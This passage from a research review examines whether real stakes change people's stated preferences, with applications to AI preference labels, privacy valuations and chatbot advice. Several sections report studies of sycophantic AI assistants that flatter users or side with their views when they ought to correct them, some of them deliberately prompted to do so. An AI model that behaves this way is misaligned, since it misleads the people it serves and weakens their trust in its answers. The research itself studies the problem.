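Even when real stakes change people's answers, the new answers may be less useful. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) tested this with snacks in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*. Hungry participants in a laboratory first valued 144 snacks from 0 to 4. They then made 300 choices between pairs, knowing that they might get one of the snacks they picked.

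One group rated how much they would like to eat each snack, with nothing at stake. Another group bid up to $4 under the BDM procedure. A third group also rated the snacks, but knew that the researchers might draw two at random and give them the one they had rated higher. Under this rule, participants do best by rating honestly, and the rule takes only one sentence to explain.

The researchers counted how often people later chose the snack they had valued more highly. Guessing would give 50%. They then repeated the experiment online with 80 snacks and 200 choices:

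| How people valued the snacks | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid ratings | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Paid bids | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| Ratings with a snack at stake | 76.1% | 73.2% |

The paid bids did worst both times. The gap was small online, and whether it was statistically significant depended on how the researchers treated ties. The two kinds of ratings did about equally well.

The bids seem to have done badly because people bid within a narrow range. The average bid in the laboratory was $1.09, while the average unpaid rating was 2.12. Someone who bids $1.00 for crisps and $1.10 for chocolate may prefer chocolate, but a small error in either bid could reverse the order. When the researchers left out pairs of snacks with values within half a point of each other, the gap between unpaid ratings and bids in the laboratory shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.5.

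The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because people who gave unpaid ratings had more reason to make their later choices carefully. Any prize they received came from those choices, while the other two groups had a 50% chance that their valuations would count instead. That difference can't explain why bids did worse than ratings with a snack at stake, because those two groups faced the same odds.

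The result is reassuring for anyone who needs to know only which of two things a person will choose, such as developers collecting pairwise labels. It is less useful for setting a price, since you can't tell from a rating of 3.2 whether someone would pay a dollar. Snacks are also easy to judge. People know whether they like chocolate, but they may not know which of two answers about tax law is right, and they have no reason to find out when the rating is unpaid.

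### The same average and the opposite effect

Nearly all of these studies test whether real stakes change the average answer. Fitzgerald argues that this is the wrong test for most modern experiments, which aim to measure a treatment effect, the change in an outcome caused by deliberately changing one thing.

Fitzgerald gives the example of a sustainability label on food. A researcher wants to know whether the label makes people willing to pay more. Suppose the average bids are as follows:

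| Stakes | Without the label | With the label | Average | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | $10 | $12 | $11 | +$2 |
| Imagined | $12 | $10 | $11 | −$2 |

The label raises real bids by $2 but lowers imagined ones by $2. Someone who compared only the averages, which are $11 in both rows, would miss this and conclude that the stakes don't matter. A company that relied on the imagined bids would remove a label that customers were willing to pay for.

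The same numbers fit into one equation. Let *L* be 1 for food with the label and 0 without it, and let *H* be 1 for imagined stakes and 0 for real ones. Then

$$\text{average bid} = 10 + 2L + 2H - 4LH$$

The bias in the level is how much the average bid changes when the stakes become imaginary. Bids rise by $2 for food without the label and fall by $2 ($2 − $4 = −$2) for food with it. With half the bids in each group, the overall average doesn't change. The bias in the treatment effect is the −4 in the last term, which is how much imaginary stakes change the effect of the label.

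A study that varies only the stakes can't detect whether they change the effect of the label, however many people take part. Imagined stakes can also change the bids without changing the label's effect. If they added $5 to every bid, the bids would all be too high, but the estimated effect of the label would be exactly right.

This matters because researchers use studies of levels to justify dropping real stakes. Fitzgerald looked at 36 articles that cited two of the studies with null results, and a third cited them for this purpose.

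It is less clear how often imagined stakes distort the measured effect of something else, such as a change in wording. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and another factor. In one, 348 people divided five euros with a stranger. They gave away about 9 percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary than when it was real. Imagined stakes also lowered the estimated effect of describing the decision as giving instead of taking by about 9.5 points, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero.

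In another experiment, people chose whether to buy yogurt, some of them in a virtual-reality supermarket. They were 18 percentage points more likely to buy when the stakes were imagined. Imagined stakes changed the effect of virtual reality on buying by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The third experiment tested whether an irrelevant number sways people's estimates. Imagined stakes again clearly shifted the estimates, but did not clearly change the irrelevant number's effect on them.

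None of the three experiments demonstrates a biased treatment effect. They mostly show how hard such a bias is to measure. According to Fitzgerald, detecting a bias half the size of a treatment effect takes eight times as many participants as detecting the effect itself.

Fitzgerald's best example of a real reversal comes from research on vaccination. An incentive based on donations made people say that they were less willing to get vaccinated, yet it made them more likely to do so. People who said they wanted the vaccine were also much more likely to get it, so their answers were informative about who would go. They were misleading about what the incentive would do. (More than the stakes changed here, since getting vaccinated also takes time and planning.)

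Real stakes may rarely reverse people's answers. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five field studies of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) with imagined versions of the same situations. The imagined versions gave some indication of the direction of the real effects but did not reliably show their size.

### What cancels when people compare two assistants

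A comparison of two AI models measures a treatment effect, because the model is what researchers deliberately vary. If imagining the purchase adds $2 to what Ruth says she would pay for each assistant, the difference between the two prices stays the same. The ranking can still be wrong, as it could be with the CardinalPrefs prices, if she overstates what she would pay for one quality more than for another. For example, politeness is pleasant to imagine, so she might name a higher price for the agreeable assistant even if she would actually pay more for the blunt one.

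Pairwise labels record which answer someone prefers but not how much they value it, so they can't have the error that the meta-analyses mostly measure. The meta-analyses matter more to a company that wants to know how many people would buy a subscription, or to researchers who ask people to name a price. The danger for pairwise labels is that when nothing is at stake, people give some qualities too much weight and others too little.

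*External validity of inferred attribute non‐attendance* (2026) provides some direct evidence that real stakes change how people choose. In its laboratory experiment on emissions permits, the options differed in four respects. The analysis showed people ignoring two of the four when the payoffs were imaginary, but there was no sign that they ignored any when the payoffs were real.

In the experiments on sharing money, people were more generous when the money was imaginary, which suggests that they exaggerate how much they value qualities they feel they ought to value. For an AI assistant, these might include fairness and privacy. Unpaid labels might also give too much weight to tone and too little to accuracy, because accuracy takes more effort to check than tone. These are guesses from experiments on other things, and they could be wrong for particular users or tasks.

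A developer can test whether real stakes change the gap between the assistants by randomly assigning both the assistant and the stakes, as in the food label example. By Fitzgerald's calculation, a convincing answer may require many more participants than the original comparison.

### $11.20 a month to keep people out

This kind of exaggeration may well affect answers about privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices, each time picking one of two subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company would review conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

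Zou estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would pick a plan. Ruling out human review raised that chance by about 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar in price lowered it by about one point. Dividing the first effect by the second, before rounding, values ruling out human review at $11.20 a month. By the same method, avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

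The plans were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the one they picked or got to use it. Zou acknowledges this and describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices. The figures also leave out every choice in which someone declined both plans, so they don't show what an average user would pay.

If the only problem is that people spend imaginary dollars more freely than real ones, the relative valuations still hold. For example, if a real dollar mattered twice as much to people as an imaginary one, the three figures would fall to $5.60, $3.23 and about $1.50, and human review would still be what people most wanted to avoid.

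The ranking could be wrong if people exaggerate some worries more than others. Picturing a stranger reading your messages is unpleasant, perhaps more so in a survey that has just asked how sensitive those messages are. If people overstated this worry fourfold but were accurate about advertising, avoiding human review would be worth $2.80, less than the $6.46 for avoiding advertising. Zou relies on the ranking in suggesting that companies competing on privacy might do better to stress guarantees about human access than policies on training.

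The value people placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks they considered harmless to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while the value they placed on avoiding advertising hardly changed. People were evidently paying attention to the descriptions. But they could also exaggerate more when a task is more sensitive, so this pattern doesn't rule out exaggeration.

The users' behaviour outside the survey gives some reason to doubt their answers. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also cites an earlier experiment in which small incentives and inconveniences had more influence than people's stated wishes on whether they protected their data.

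However, the 18% is an imperfect measure of how much people care, because about 60% of the users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Someone who doesn't know about a risk won't pay to avoid it, even if she would once she understood it. The survey showed each plan's policy next to its price, which is more than most people see when they sign up for an assistant.

Zou proposes checking the figures against what users do when a company launches a privacy feature or changes its price. Those users would have money at stake, but any who missed the announcement would look as if they didn't care. A cleaner test would be to show two groups the same plans in the same words and tell one group that some participants would have to buy a plan they had chosen.

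## Whether consequential choices bear out users' ratings of AI

People in the privacy survey may have claimed to care more than they do, whereas the worry with agreeable AI is that people want something they don't admit to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey of what people expect from AI, in which truthfulness came up more often than any other value. Yet the same people may click on whichever reply takes their side. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when it ought to correct them, and a common explanation is that annotators reward this behaviour. If annotators do so only because their clicks have no consequences for them, training on their labels produces assistants more agreeable than people would choose for their own use.

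### What three collections of labels reward

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreement in three public datasets. They had a language model place each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. They then counted how often the reply that people preferred was the more agreeable one:

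| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the Bradley-Terry model, 59% corresponds to a lead of just over a third of a point. Some of that lead may not be due to agreement, since a reply that supports the user can also be longer or better informed.

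Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so the researchers also sorted the users' claims by whether they were valid. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The importance of the claim had no consistent effect either. From the least to the most consequential claims, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. (These stakes belong to the user's situation. The label itself had no consequences for the person giving it.)

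Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the three groups of annotators understood their job differently. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on an open website, HH-RLHF had crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, recruited people in five countries. The datasets also contain different models and different claims, so this explanation is only a guess, but it is clearly too simple to say that annotators reward flattery.

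### Blunt, ordinary and extra agreeable

The labels can't show how much agreement people want, because nobody deliberately varied how much the AI agreed. Naveed and Fain varied this by giving each of 398 people one of four versions of the same model. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be extremely sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. About half the participants discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and the others got feedback on emails they had written.

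People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but it was the most reliable in a separate test where a user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. It was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the extremely sycophantic one. People did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. They seem to have disliked bluntness without preferring extra flattery.

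A study of personal advice found more enthusiasm for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled assistants and picked the one they would most want to continue with. One assistant was sycophantic, one was neutral and avoided taking sides, and one was challenging and argued back. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. An ordinary chatbot is more agreeable than the neutral or challenging one, so this result doesn't conflict with the finding about extra flattery.

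The question, as worded, asked for a stated preference. In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic assistant continued to feel better understood and to find their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. People rating a single conversation could not have taken that difference into account.

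### Subscriptions that nobody could buy

*PRISM-X* comes closer to putting a price on these preferences. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to compare four unlabelled assistants. The first was a generic model. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the second on the ratings everyone gave in PRISM, and the third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each participant's own ratings. The fourth was a generic model given a written description of the user.

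Participants first picked a favourite after seeing one reply from each. They then talked to all four, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a week's subscription to each. The last three columns compare each assistant with the generic one:

| Assistant | Favourite after one reply | Odds of being ranked first | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with personal adjustment | 31.8% | 1.7 times | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
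| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 1.6 times | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Generic, with a description of the user | 17.7% | 0.8 times | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The assistants ranked in the same order on all four measures. Fine-tuning on people's ratings produced assistants that the same people liked better, but another language model scored these assistants as more sycophantic, by half a point on a 10-point scale.

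Sycophancy probably explains only a small part of the difference in ratings between the fine-tuned assistants and the other two. Among replies of similar length, and with three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, so half a point of sycophancy would account for about 1.1 points, or roughly a sixth of the difference. By the same calculation, giving more specific answers would account for about a third. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply also went with 1.57 times the odds of it being the favourite. These are correlations, so the shares are rough.

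The paper's main text calls the bids hypothetical. The instructions promised a sale by a variant of the BDM procedure, but it never took place. At the debriefing, the researchers explained that they could not provide subscriptions, for technical and ethical reasons.

Participants learned this only afterwards and, as with Karim's $15, the bids don't show who had believed the offer. Some participants were also confused about what a buyer would pay. Each correct answer to the two practice questions on this went with a bid about 50 cents lower, a large difference when the average bid was $2.96. The gaps between assistants stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for this, so the misunderstanding seems to have raised bids overall without affecting the comparison.

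The bids may have been little more than ratings expressed in dollars. A participant's highest rating and highest bid went to the same assistant 72.3% of the time, slightly more often than the highest rating matched the top rank (68.8%). But participants' stated favourite was the assistant they wrote to first, or wrote to most, only about 30-39% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by chance. This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because people may also write more to an assistant that hasn't answered their question. The researchers describe preference judgements as "cheap" and call for studies with real stakes.

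### Asking for the same chatbot again

One study did carry out some of its participants' choices. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Of the 30, 24 had real stakes. For example, participants split $3 with a stranger, invested in a stock fund and received its value a year later, or chose how many tables of digits to count at 25 cents each. The other six were hypothetical, such as a choice between two car leases.

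Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. About a third of the time, they then decided alone. Otherwise, they first talked for around three minutes to a chatbot running on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Half of these chatbots had ordinary instructions, and the other half had the same instructions plus a sentence telling them to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

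Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra sentence, the share was 77%.

Participants then rated the conversation from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew that one of these choices would take effect for 1% of them.

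| Outcome | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Here the ratings and the consequential choice agree. Extra sycophancy made people rate the chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable, and slightly fewer of them asked for it again. The fall in demand is not significant at the 5% level, but its margin of error runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points, which practically rules out that people were keen to have more flattery. The choice could also detect a preference, since people clearly asked for the newer model more often.

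The stakes were tiny, though. Only 1% of participants were selected, and each made about six such choices, so any one choice had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of counting. A mistake would have meant three minutes with a chatbot they liked less. Participants also made the choice straight after the ratings, and someone who has just called a chatbot useless is unlikely to choose it again, whether or not the answer counts.

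Before the conversation, participants made another consequential choice, saying whether they would rather talk to an AI about the current decision or a later one. The researchers again carried out one answer for 1% of people. Participants asked for AI more often on complex decisions and those with a right answer, and less often on moral ones. They gave higher ratings to the conversations they had asked for. This fits the idea that people seek AI advice where they expect it to be useful, although they may also have rated those conversations generously to justify having wanted them.

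The experiment didn't include a blunt assistant, so these results don't show that people would choose one. The ordinary chatbot was a fair stand-in for what people normally use. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, every one favoured the user's leaning. Unpaid ratings suggest that people like this ordinary level of agreement better than bluntness and at least as much as extra flattery, but only the comparison with extra flattery is now backed by a consequential choice.

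### Agreeable advice brought opponents closer together

People can enjoy agreeable advice and still be worse off for following it, so Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of participants who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, the two groups' choices were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. With the chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth, and both groups moved roughly equally towards each other. The gap would have grown if the chatbot had reinforced what people already thought.

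This surprised most experts. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% had predicted that sycophantic advice would widen the gap, and only 10% expected it to narrow by as much as it did. (The survey had just asked them how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which probably encouraged gloomy predictions.)

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though often by too little to distinguish from chance. It widened by a nearly significant amount in only one, a hypothetical purchase of coffee. One or two such results are likely by chance among 30 tests, so this one is little evidence that the lack of real stakes widened the gap.

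The gap seems to have narrowed because the ordinary chatbot gave people information. On questions with a right answer, people who had talked to it made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. It favoured their side but also mentioned things they had missed. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some flattery and discount it, and the gap did narrow more among people who used AI at least weekly. The extra-sycophantic chatbot, which people liked slightly less, gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers, and the gap hardly changed among people who talked to it.

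This may help to explain why sycophancy was associated with higher ratings in *PRISM-X* and lower ones here. The ratings were unpaid in both studies, but people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were usually rating advice about a decision that could cost them money, whereas those in *PRISM-X* were chatting about their values, a controversy or how they felt. Having a use for the answer could make people less tolerant of flattery even when the rating itself has no consequences. The extra sentence could equally have made the answers more sycophantic than people like. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same decision to some people for real money and to others for imaginary money, which this experiment didn't do.

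### A trusted adviser and an unchanged donation

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that participants' ratings did not match their behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to divide the prize as the winner had chosen. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

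People thought far more highly of the AI. They rated it more rational than the human advisers, by 0.98 standard deviations, and more trustworthy, by 0.92. They also found its advice more convincing (0.91) and of higher quality (0.89). Yet the donations were much the same:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
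| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The real-money donations don't show that the ratings were meaningless, because the two measure different things. Someone can think an adviser is excellent and still give what she had planned to give. The ratings would be wrong if, for example, people rated the AI higher but picked the human when they had to choose an adviser. Nobody in this experiment chose between advisers. Despite the word "prefer" in the paper's title, each participant rated only the one adviser they had met.

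The two kinds of adviser also gave nearly the same advice. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. A participant who trusted the AI completely and one who reluctantly followed a stranger would have ended up donating almost the same sum. (Asked directly how it would split the money, with no conversation, the same AI gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. Talking to people evidently made its suggestions more like theirs.)

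The advisers' agreement with participants may have contributed to both results, because an adviser who approves of a plan is pleasant to deal with and gives the participant little reason to change it. The AI endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47%. Hardly any adviser, AI or human, challenged it.

The high ratings may also be partly due to weak competition. The human advisers were other participants doing a paid task, and they wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human, but excluding these people didn't change the main results.

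The experiment also does not show that AI advice has no effect on donations. About 420 people made a decision, and their donations varied widely. The group with AI advice gave £4.60 less than the group without advice, but a rough calculation from the published test suggests the true difference could be anywhere from £10.30 less to £1.10 more. A drop of £10.30 would cut donations by a third, which would matter a great deal to the charity. Maier and colleagues also calculated how much better the data fit "no difference" than a range of plausible differences. The ratio was only 2.4 to 1 for AI advice against no advice, which is weak evidence, and 5.2 to 1 for AI against human advice, which is moderate.

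### The same question with and without stakes

Neither experiment with real consequences could measure how much the stakes changed people's answers, because neither included a group that answered the same question hypothetically. Conlon and Schwardmann told everyone that their choice of chatbot might count, and Maier and colleagues told everyone that the lottery money was real.

A study testing whether consequential choices bear out users' ratings might start with two assistants built from the same model, one with ordinary instructions and one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Unpaid ratings favour the more agreeable option in this comparison. Using one model keeps other differences small and makes the prize easy to deliver, since the researcher only has to run it with one of two sets of instructions.

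Participants would try both assistants, unlabelled, on questions of their own. The researcher would then ask everyone the same question: which of these do you want to use for the next month? Before they answer, a random half would be told that they will get the assistant they pick. The other half would be told that a coin toss will decide, but that they should answer as if the choice were theirs. Both groups would then get one of the assistants for a month, so they would differ only in whether their answer determines which one.

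Suppose 55% of the people with the coin toss pick the ordinary, more agreeable assistant, but only 45% of those with a real choice do. The hypothetical bias is then 10 percentage points, enough to change which assistant the majority picks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researcher needs about 390 people in each group, or about 1,570 in each for a difference of 5 points.

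The researcher should collect ratings from a third group, or after the choice, so that people don't choose an assistant just to match a rating they have just given. The researcher should also decide in advance what the assistants will be used for. Someone may want the blunt one for her tax form and the agreeable one after an argument with her sister, and a single question about "an assistant" would average these preferences. The simplest solution is to run the experiment separately for each use.

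The choice would still follow a short trial, but some of what people like or dislike about an assistant may take weeks to appear. The researcher could let everyone switch after two weeks. Switching has to be free and take one click, and the software should ask each person to choose one assistant or the other. Otherwise many would keep the one they had out of inertia, and the researcher would count them as satisfied.

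## Predicting decisions from words, ratings and past choices

Researchers can test any measure of preference, paid or unpaid, by checking whether it predicts what the person later decides. If someone says she prefers one assistant but switches to another two weeks later, her first answer seems a poor guide to what she wanted. Hascher and colleagues ran this test with snacks and found that unpaid ratings predicted decisions better than paid bids did. Ghafouri and colleagues treat predicting later decisions as one sign of a genuine preference, along with consistent answers across days and wordings.

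A stranger could guess many of Ruth's decisions correctly, because most people refuse an offer that is plainly worse. A useful measure has to predict her decisions better than the stranger does. Even the best possible measure would fall short of 100% accuracy, because people don't always decide the same way when they face the same choice twice.

### Thirteen lotteries and a set of instructions

The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang ran this test with real money for *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions, in their own words, for an AI agent that would choose between other lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

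The researchers gave one agent only a participant's first 13 choices and another only that participant's written instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each predicted. Participants didn't know about this comparison when they made the new choices. If they had, some might have followed their own instructions to make the second agent look good.

The payment rule gave participants a reason to take every stage seriously. The researchers drew one of four sets of 13 decisions about the new lotteries. One set was the participant's own, two came from the agents, and the last came from the agent she had said she would rather rely on. They then drew one decision from that set and played the lottery for real money. The participant's first 13 choices and her instructions therefore affected her bonus only through an agent.

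The analysis covers 267 people, after the researchers removed six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted text in.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| The first 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between instructions and past choices is small, about 0.4 of a decision per person, but statistically clear. Instructions added six points over an agent given no information, and past choices added nine.

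Both the instructions and the choices could change the bonus, so the three points measure the difference between stating a preference and making a choice. They don't show whether stakes matter, because nobody wrote unpaid instructions or made unpaid choices.

The test also favoured past choices because the new lottery pairs resembled the old ones. Five of the 13 new pairs were slightly altered versions of old ones, and two were old pairs with prizes ten times larger. The other six tested for the same patterns of behaviour with new probabilities. Written instructions might predict better when the new decisions are less like the old ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

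The agent did as well with two past choices as with the instructions, as long as the choices came from pairs on which people tend to differ. With two choices from easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better, it reached only 68%. Like a golden question, an easy pair shows little more than whether someone is paying attention.

### What the instructions left out

The information in the 13 choices was fairly simple. A standard economic model that reduced them to little more than one number, the person's taste for risk, predicted 75% of the new choices, as good a result as the AI agent's. People could presumably have described their taste for risk in a sentence or two.

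To test whether written instructions could capture people's preferences, Ellis and Huang had Claude, the model behind the agents, write instructions based on each person's first 13 choices. An agent given these instructions predicted 73% of choices, about as many as one that saw the 13 choices themselves. So instructions can contain the information, and people had left some of it out. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own averaged 239, so some of the difference may be due to effort. The results also depended on which model wrote the instructions. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude, its own instructions did no better than the human ones, but it predicted 74% when it used Claude's.

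People with more complicated preferences seem to have found them harder to explain. Some of the lottery pairs tested for departures from standard economic theory, such as choosing a certain sum over a gamble but switching to the gamble when both options become less likely. Among people who showed no departures, instructions and choices predicted decisions about equally well. Each departure lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 points and of choices by 2.6.

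Participants couldn't tell which agent would serve them better. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that went on to match more of their own choices, and chance could explain the difference from 50%. Most had picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were wrong. This was a consequential choice, with money depending on it, and it was hardly more informative than a coin toss. Real stakes give people a reason to pick the better agent without telling them which one it is. (The test was also hard to pass. The agents usually differed little, and over only 13 decisions the one that came out ahead was sometimes just lucky.)

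### The most that anyone could predict

Nobody could have reached a match rate of 100%, because people often answer the same question differently, so 74% is better than it looks. Five of the first 13 lottery pairs came from an experiment in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015). Participants answered the same questions three times, far apart, knowing that one answer would count. Ninety per cent changed an answer at least once, almost always on questions with no clearly better option. When they were told that questions would be repeated three times in a row, 71% still gave different answers. Most of these people said they did so deliberately, typically to spread their risk.

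Other lottery experiments measured how often people changed their choice when a pair was repeated. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people switched on slightly more than 29% of 91 repeated pairs, although the more popular lottery changed in only four of the 91. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found rates from 16% to nearly 30%, depending on how hard the lotteries were to compare.

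A researcher can turn a repeat rate into a rough ceiling for prediction. As with repeated labels, people who pick their favourite with probability *q* repeat themselves at a rate of $r = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Someone who knew every favourite would then predict correctly with probability

$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

With a repeat rate of 71%, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 82% if people are equally certain about every pair. It is lower if their certainty varies, and falls to 71% if they are sure about some pairs and choose at random on the rest. The agent that saw past choices scored 69% on the hard questions. If its participants were about as consistent as those in the 91-pair experiment, it had little room to improve.

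The same calculation is useful for reward models. The one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of the "much better" judgements. People repeated those judgements 73.9% of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy is between 74% and 85%. The model may be close to the ceiling or well short of it, and the ceiling is uncertain because it is based on only 46 repeated judgements. A general-purpose language model correctly predicted 59.6% on the same pairs, so it clearly had room to improve.

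An honest answer can predict a later decision badly if the person's view changes in the meantime. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person completed at least three sessions of 60 pairs, with the same six pairs appearing twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the patients were hard to compare. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Carelessness alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so some people's way of deciding had probably changed.

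### Seven priorities and 29,347 replies

The lottery experiment gave people a stake in everything they stated or chose. In the PRISM dataset, no answer had consequences, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could only compare unpaid answers with each other. They checked, across 29,347 replies, whether people who had said they cared more about one of seven qualities, such as factuality, safety or creativity, gave higher scores to replies that had more of it.

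The answer depended on how they measured the quality. One set of measures used only the text. For example, a reply scored as factual if it had many numbers and capitalised names, and as safe if it had many cautionary phrases. A second set combined twelve features of the text to match readers' impressions as closely as possible. A third used only other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the reply.

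With the text measures, people's priorities had no average relationship to their ratings (0.00). The figure was 0.33 with the combined measures and 0.85 with other people's impressions. These figures are the extra rating points, out of 100, when both the priority and the quality are one standard deviation higher, so even 0.85 is modest. The priorities and ratings were the same in all three comparisons. A person who wants safe answers may not want a lot of warnings, so the first result alone doesn't show that people don't know what they want.

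When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, the average relationship disappeared. This suggests that other people's impressions don't just reflect which models are good. However, impressions averaged over many people are also less noisy than the combined text measures, which predicted individual readers' impressions only weakly. The improvement could therefore come partly from less noise, and not only from a closer match in meaning.

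Reply length mattered more than any other feature, but the survey never asked about it. Replies one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation scored about 5.6 points higher. People's seven relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The software that searched the comments caught only about a fifth of such requests, so these results describe the explicit ones.

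Personal information did little to help predict which reply a particular person would prefer. A model of what people like in general ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding written comments, the most useful personal information, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more pair in 800. Stated priorities made no detectable difference, and demographic details made the predictions worse. A better general model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

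People did differ in how much they valued length, typically by about three-quarters of the average effect. But the median person had only six conversations, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations were almost unrelated. Two lottery choices were informative because the researchers had designed the pairs to reveal one simple trait, whereas six conversations about whatever came to mind reveal a little about many traits at once.

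### Four reasons for a gap

People's statements can differ from their choices for several reasons. When their answers have no consequences, people may exaggerate or not bother to think, which is a plausible explanation for the gaps seen with privacy surveys and flattering chatbots. Poor self-knowledge, mismatched measures and noise can each produce a gap too, and paying people wouldn't necessarily close a gap that has one of these causes.

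Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) favour poor self-knowledge as the explanation in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The emails differed in urgency, the effort of writing, the importance of the other person and whether the message was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as most important, but their choices had depended on effort, and urgency had no overall effect.

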